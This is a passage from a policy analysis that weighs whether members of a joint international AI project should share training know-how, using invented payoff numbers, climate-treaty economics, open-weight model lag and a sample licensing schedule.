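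| Does the state join? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Under members-only sharing, the state pays 10 for benefits worth 13, a net gain of 3. Staying out would give it 2, perhaps from free models and its own research, so it joins. But the margin is thin, and the state would stay out if the know-how were worth less than 3 to it or if staying out became worth more than 3.

Publication takes nothing away from members, so the state would still end up with 3 if it joined. But it could now read the project's methods without paying. That know-how is worth 4, which raises the value of staying out from 2 to 6, so the state stays out.

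Outsiders may get less from published methods than members do. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that information about training often has little effect because its readers lack computing power and good data. If only members could buy advanced chips, an outsider might get 1 from the published methods instead of 4. Staying out would then be worth 3, the same as membership, so it would join. But publication would probably reduce the project's profits, because competitors could copy its models.

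Secrecy removes the know-how and halves the value of contracts and training, because the state's engineers would do narrower jobs and learn less. The state would then pay 10 for benefits worth 8, so it would refuse even if its outside option were worth nothing.

A secret project can still attract the state if it becomes more profitable and the state's alternatives get worse. If competitors cannot copy the models, the state's profit share might rise from 1 to 4. If its outside option also falls from 2 to 0, perhaps because the members control the supply of advanced chips, the state joins and gains 1. Neither change is enough alone. If only profits rise, the state still does better outside, and if only the outside option falls, it loses 2 by joining.

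The state that joins this profitable, secretive project is worse off than when it was outside with an alternative worth 2. It joins because it no longer has that alternative. Dennis and colleagues warn of something similar, which they class as coercion. Leading AI states could restrict trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restrictions for governments that accept their terms.

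### What economists have learned from climate treaties

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate treaties since the 1990s. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) explains that a treaty is internally stable if its members gain more inside than they would outside, and externally stable if no outsider wants to join. The joining condition above is essentially a test of internal stability.

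A country that stays out of a climate treaty still enjoys the cleaner air, and the standard models predict that only two or three countries will join unless joining brings some extra reward, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). A joint AI project can attract members more easily because it can refuse outsiders the use of its AI models. But if the project makes AI safer for the whole world, outsiders benefit too.

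One remedy economists have proposed is to share technology only among members. *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1995) used a model to show that countries may keep to an unstable environmental treaty if it is tied to an agreement on joint research. A country that left the treaty would also lose the research.

Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, made the mechanism more precise. In Rubio's model, members pool their research completely, while a fraction γ (gamma) of it leaks to outsiders. A country outside the agreement that invests *x* in research, while all the others together invest *X*, ends up with the equivalent of

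*x* + γ*X*

Suppose ten countries each invest one unit in research. As members, they each benefit from all 10 units. If one country leaves but still invests one unit, and a tenth of the others' research leaks to it, it benefits from only 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 units. If eight tenths of their research leaks, it benefits from 8.2 units and loses little by leaving. Rubio finds that an agreement among all countries is stable if leakage is fairly small and climate damage is serious enough to justify developing a completely clean technology.

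This argument for keeping secrets from outsiders works only if members share with one another. Under need-to-know secrecy, little research would reach other members either. If only a tenth of each member's research reached the others, each of the ten would have 1.9, the same as the country that left, so the project would have stopped the leak without giving any country a reason to belong.

These theoretical results depend on the models' assumptions. Rubio reviewed studies that put realistic numbers into such models. In some, sharing technology increased membership, while the results of others were more pessimistic.

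A project can also keep its members by penalizing outsiders. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares rewards for members of a climate treaty, including technology cooperation, with penalties for countries that stay out. The two methods produced groups of similar size. Penalties cut emissions more, but rewards left the countries better off in total. Penalties also had to be set at a higher rate than rewards to get every country to join.

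A secretive AI project would have fewer rewards to offer, so it would probably rely more on penalties. Under Forethought's plan, which also offers rewards, countries that broke the project's rules would lose all AI-related trade.

### How good is the alternative?

A state that stays out of a joint project can already download the weights of capable models for free. On 3 December 2026 the best of these open-weight models was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

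So a state that only wants to use good models can have one that is about three months old, or about six if it won't use a Chinese one. It still has to pay for the computers to run the model, unless it rents one instead. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi's developer charges half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, measures an average of four months since January 2026. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in general, and notes that a state's reasons to sign a treaty may depend heavily on this gap. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A joint project that let its members use such models would give them a longer lead than these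 estimates.

The short lag is a particular problem for a secretive project. Members can use an open-weight model for much of what the project's own model would do, but they can't learn from it how to train the next one. A project that withholds that know-how therefore has to attract members mainly by offering access to its models, the benefit with the closest free substitute.

The lag could grow if the companies that spend heavily on training open-weight models stopped giving the weights away. Members of a joint project might also ban large training runs outside the project in their own countries. But they could not impose the ban on China unless China joined, and the best open-weight model is now Chinese.

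Some states have worse alternatives than these figures imply. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI development could leave billions of people, especially in poorer countries, without meaningful access to its benefits. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection, according to Dennis and colleagues. A government in that position might accept terms that France or Japan would refuse, if it could afford the contribution.

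A project may also choose to give benefits to countries that don't join. Forethought would do so for those that follow the project's rules, so that they have less reason to steal model weights or race. This makes sense as a safety measure, but each benefit to outsiders makes it harder for members to justify their contributions.

### Joining and staying

The calculation so far covers a single decision, but a member has to decide again each time the project asks for more money. Suppose the contribution of 10 pays for five years. Under members-only sharing, the state has by then learned most of what it can from the project, and further know-how is worth only 1. Another five years would bring benefits of 10 for a contribution of 10, a net gain of 0. The state would have at least 2 outside the project, and probably more because it can now train better models of its own, so it leaves.

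In the secretive project with high profits and no alternative, the state would again get 11 for 10 after five years, so it stays. As at ITER, know-how that a member has already received gives it no reason to stay, but the use of a model does, because it has value only while it continues.

The difference would be smaller if methods went out of date quickly. An ITER member can use a good welding method for decades, but a training method may be obsolete within a year or two. If the project kept making discoveries, new know-how might still be worth 4 after five years, and the sharing project would also keep its member.

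Continuing access also makes members dependent on whoever provides it. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might build its economy and public services around another country's AI systems and then be threatened with losing them unless it changes its policies. Access already depends partly on where people live. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

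A careful government would value access to the models less if it might lose it. If it saw a one in five chance of being cut off at the start, it would value access at 4 instead of 5. That alone would cancel the gain of 1 from joining the secretive, profitable project and leave the government indifferent between joining and staying out.

### What a leading state gives up

The state with the best models loses by sharing know-how, because it learns little from the others and gives away its lead. Secrecy therefore makes it easier for that state to join and harder for the others.

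Followers can sometimes pay the leader to share. Suppose the leader would lose 6 by sharing its methods and three followers would each gain 4, or 12 in total. The followers could pay the leader 9 between them, and all four would be better off. If the leader valued its advantage at 15 instead of 6, the followers would not be willing to pay enough.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines the related choice two rival states face between joining a treaty and racing to develop AI. Each state weighs its chance of winning and the value of victory against the risk that the race ends in catastrophe. A state far enough ahead may prefer to race, but under plausible assumptions, even one with an 80 percent chance of winning could do better in the treaty. If it still hesitated, the weaker state could offer concessions.

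In a joint project led by the United States, the other members could offer money, chips, talent, data and energy, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Forethought adds that other countries could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival programme. It admits that such threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments might behave differently if they believed another country was about to develop AGI.

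Sharing with a follower can also backfire. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which technology transfers narrow the gap so much that a state that would have given up decides to race. Because of this risk, the leader might refuse to share even if the followers offered fair terms.

### What members cannot check or rebuild

The invented numbers make secrecy look better than it should in one respect, because a vote counts as 1 whether or not the member knows what it is voting on. A government that has never seen how the models work cannot judge whether the project has tested them properly, and cannot easily tell whether it is getting the same model as the leading member or a weaker one. Eurodif's foreign partners had a similar difficulty with decisions about a process they were not allowed to understand.

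Members would also find it hard to carry on alone after a project failed if it had not shared its know-how with them. If ITER failed, its members would still have factories and people who know how to wind magnets, while members of a secretive AI project might have only a contract for a service that had stopped. Know-how is thus partly insurance, and a state that expects the project to last may not value it highly until it is too late to acquire it.

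### What could replace know-how

Under secrecy, the hypothetical state would lose 2 by joining and gain 2 by staying out, so the project must offer it another 4 before it will join. At least seven measures could provide part of that.

**Guaranteed use of the models** makes up for some of the independence that members lose. The treaty could promise every member the same model as the leader, on the same day and at the same price, and require two years' notice before anyone cut off access. Members could send requests to the project's computers without receiving the weights. This leaks relatively little about the model, although users can train their own model on the answers. Members must still trust the project to keep its promise in a crisis, when it would be most tempted to break it.

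Members would have more security if some of the computers were in their own countries. Under Forethought's plan, the eight founders other than the United States would together host half of the computing power, or about 6 percent each if they divided it equally. The shutdown switches in that plan protect members only against misuse of the models, because a country that loses access cannot get it back by turning off everyone else's.

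**Local data centres and component work** can replace some of the lost contracts and training. Dennis and colleagues think countries without a chip industry would find it very hard to start making advanced chips, but could more easily package and assemble them or build and run data centres. Workers would learn useful skills, but few that would help them design a model. The main security risk is that people with physical access to the computers might copy the model's weights. Spreading the work over many sites could also raise costs, as it did at ITER.

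**Equity**, a share in the project's ownership, pays members in money instead of know-how, so it reveals no training methods. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients can spend money on whatever they need, and that dividends would rise if AI companies took a growing part of the economy, which is when displaced workers might need the most help. But a company that runs the project could charge it inflated costs and leave little profit to divide, so members would need their own auditors.

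Equity also cannot raise every member's share of the profit, since the shares add up to 100 percent. For every member's profit to rise from 1 to 4, total profit would have to quadruple. Secrecy might help by keeping competitors away, but free models are only about three months behind, so the project might not be able to charge high prices for long.

Promises of future money deserve some scepticism too. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023. They also describe OpenAI's plan to move away from a cap on investors' returns, under which any excess would have gone to a non-profit. A treaty that set the shares of any profits in advance would be more reliable than a promise to share them later.

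**Shared safety methods** would help members check the project. The project could give them its tests for dangerous abilities, its accident reports and the tools it uses to monitor models. There is some precedent for sharing such information even with rivals, as the United States gives other governments, including China, data that helps them avoid satellite collisions. Before sharing safety research that others could misuse, the project would have to review it.

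Safety methods, however, do little to attract members. The project should want everyone who trains powerful models to use them, and once it publishes them, outsiders can use them without joining. They matter in the joining condition mainly because they help members cast better-informed votes.

**Secondments** are the best way to make up for the loss of tacit know-how, but they also leak the most. A secondee can memorise a method, and a government that placed ten people in different teams could piece together much of what the project had tried to keep separate. The project could limit secondees to safety testing and operations, but then they would learn less about training models.

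A member also needs its secondees to come back. If a leading company hires them when the posting ends, that company gets the benefit of training the member paid for. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there in 2022, according to a figure in Dennis and colleagues' report.

**Delayed release** gives members the knowledge after the project has had time to use it. The project could study the risks during the delay, and members would know when they would receive the knowledge. Moonshot did this publicly on a small scale with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It began selling access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, which it did.

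The useful length of a delay depends on what the project is releasing. If it withheld a model's weights from members for more than about three months, they could probably download an equally good model elsewhere before the delay ended. Training methods could remain valuable for longer, because a company that releases weights doesn't have to explain how it produced them. Members would have to trust the project not to extend the delay every time it expired.

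**Lower fees** reveal no secrets and require little trust. The secretive project could attract the invented state by cutting the state's contribution from 10 to 6, which would leave it a net gain of 2, the same as its outside option. But someone else would have to pay the difference, and if that were the leading member, it would probably want more votes in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists cost-sharing among the main reasons to include allies, so a project that charged them little would have less reason to admit them.

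Several substitutes can together make up enough of the loss for a state to join. Suppose a firm guarantee raises use of the models from 5 to 6, and local data centres restore contracts and training to 2. Limited secondments and delayed release together bring back know-how worth 1, and the fee falls from 10 to 9. The benefits are then 6 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 11, which leaves the state with 2 after the fee, just enough to join. If it doubted any one of these promises, it would stay out.

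### A sample schedule

A treaty could combine these substitutes by adapting ITER's tiers. ITER's rules depend mainly on when someone created the knowledge, who owns it and what a member wants to use it for. An AI treaty's rules would also have to depend on how much harm the knowledge could do. The schedule below is an illustration that no government has proposed.

| What the project holds | Members' public laboratories | Members' companies | Outsiders |
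|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and accident reports that would not help an attacker | Free | Free | Free |
| Inventions with little potential for misuse, such as better cooling for data centres | Free, irrevocable licence | Paid licence on equal terms | Paid licence under rules approved by the members |
| Training methods for models no more capable than the best open-weight model | Free, irrevocable licence after a security review | Paid licence after the same review | Nothing unless the members agree to publish |
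| Training methods for more capable models | No documents, but vetted secondees may work with some methods on site | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weights of more capable models | No copy, but guaranteed use with two years' notice of any cut | Paid use on equal terms | Restricted paid use, which the project may withdraw |
| Secret methods that a company had before it joined | Best efforts to offer a paid licence or a finished service | The same | Nothing |

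Tying the rules for training methods to the best open-weight model would limit how long the project could keep its methods secret. As open-weight models improved, the project would have to share methods it had withheld. At the present lag between open-weight and closed models, this would happen about three months after the project first matched the best closed models, plus the time for a security review. If companies stopped releasing weights, the project could keep its methods secret for much longer.

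The comparison is imperfect, because two models can be equally capable while one uses a far more efficient method. A rival with more chips could use that method to build a much more powerful model. The security review would have to consider what the method makes possible as well as what the existing model can do.

Developers' existing secrets would probably cause the most argument, because developers could claim that their best methods predated the project. As at ITER, they would have to declare these methods before signing their contracts. The project would need a permanent licence to use the methods, so that it could continue if a developer left.

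A member that withdrew would keep its irrevocable licences and could use the models until the notice period ended. Its secondees would remain bound by confidentiality, but they would keep the knowledge they had gained. These terms would let a member leave without immediately disrupting its public services, while still giving it a reason to stay.

The schedule would mean little if the leading member could declare every useful method dangerous, as the United States might with the majority of votes that Forethought proposes giving it. A safer rule would require the project to share a method after the review unless members with two thirds of the votes chose to withhold it, with a new vote every year. The United States would then need other members' votes to keep a method secret from them.
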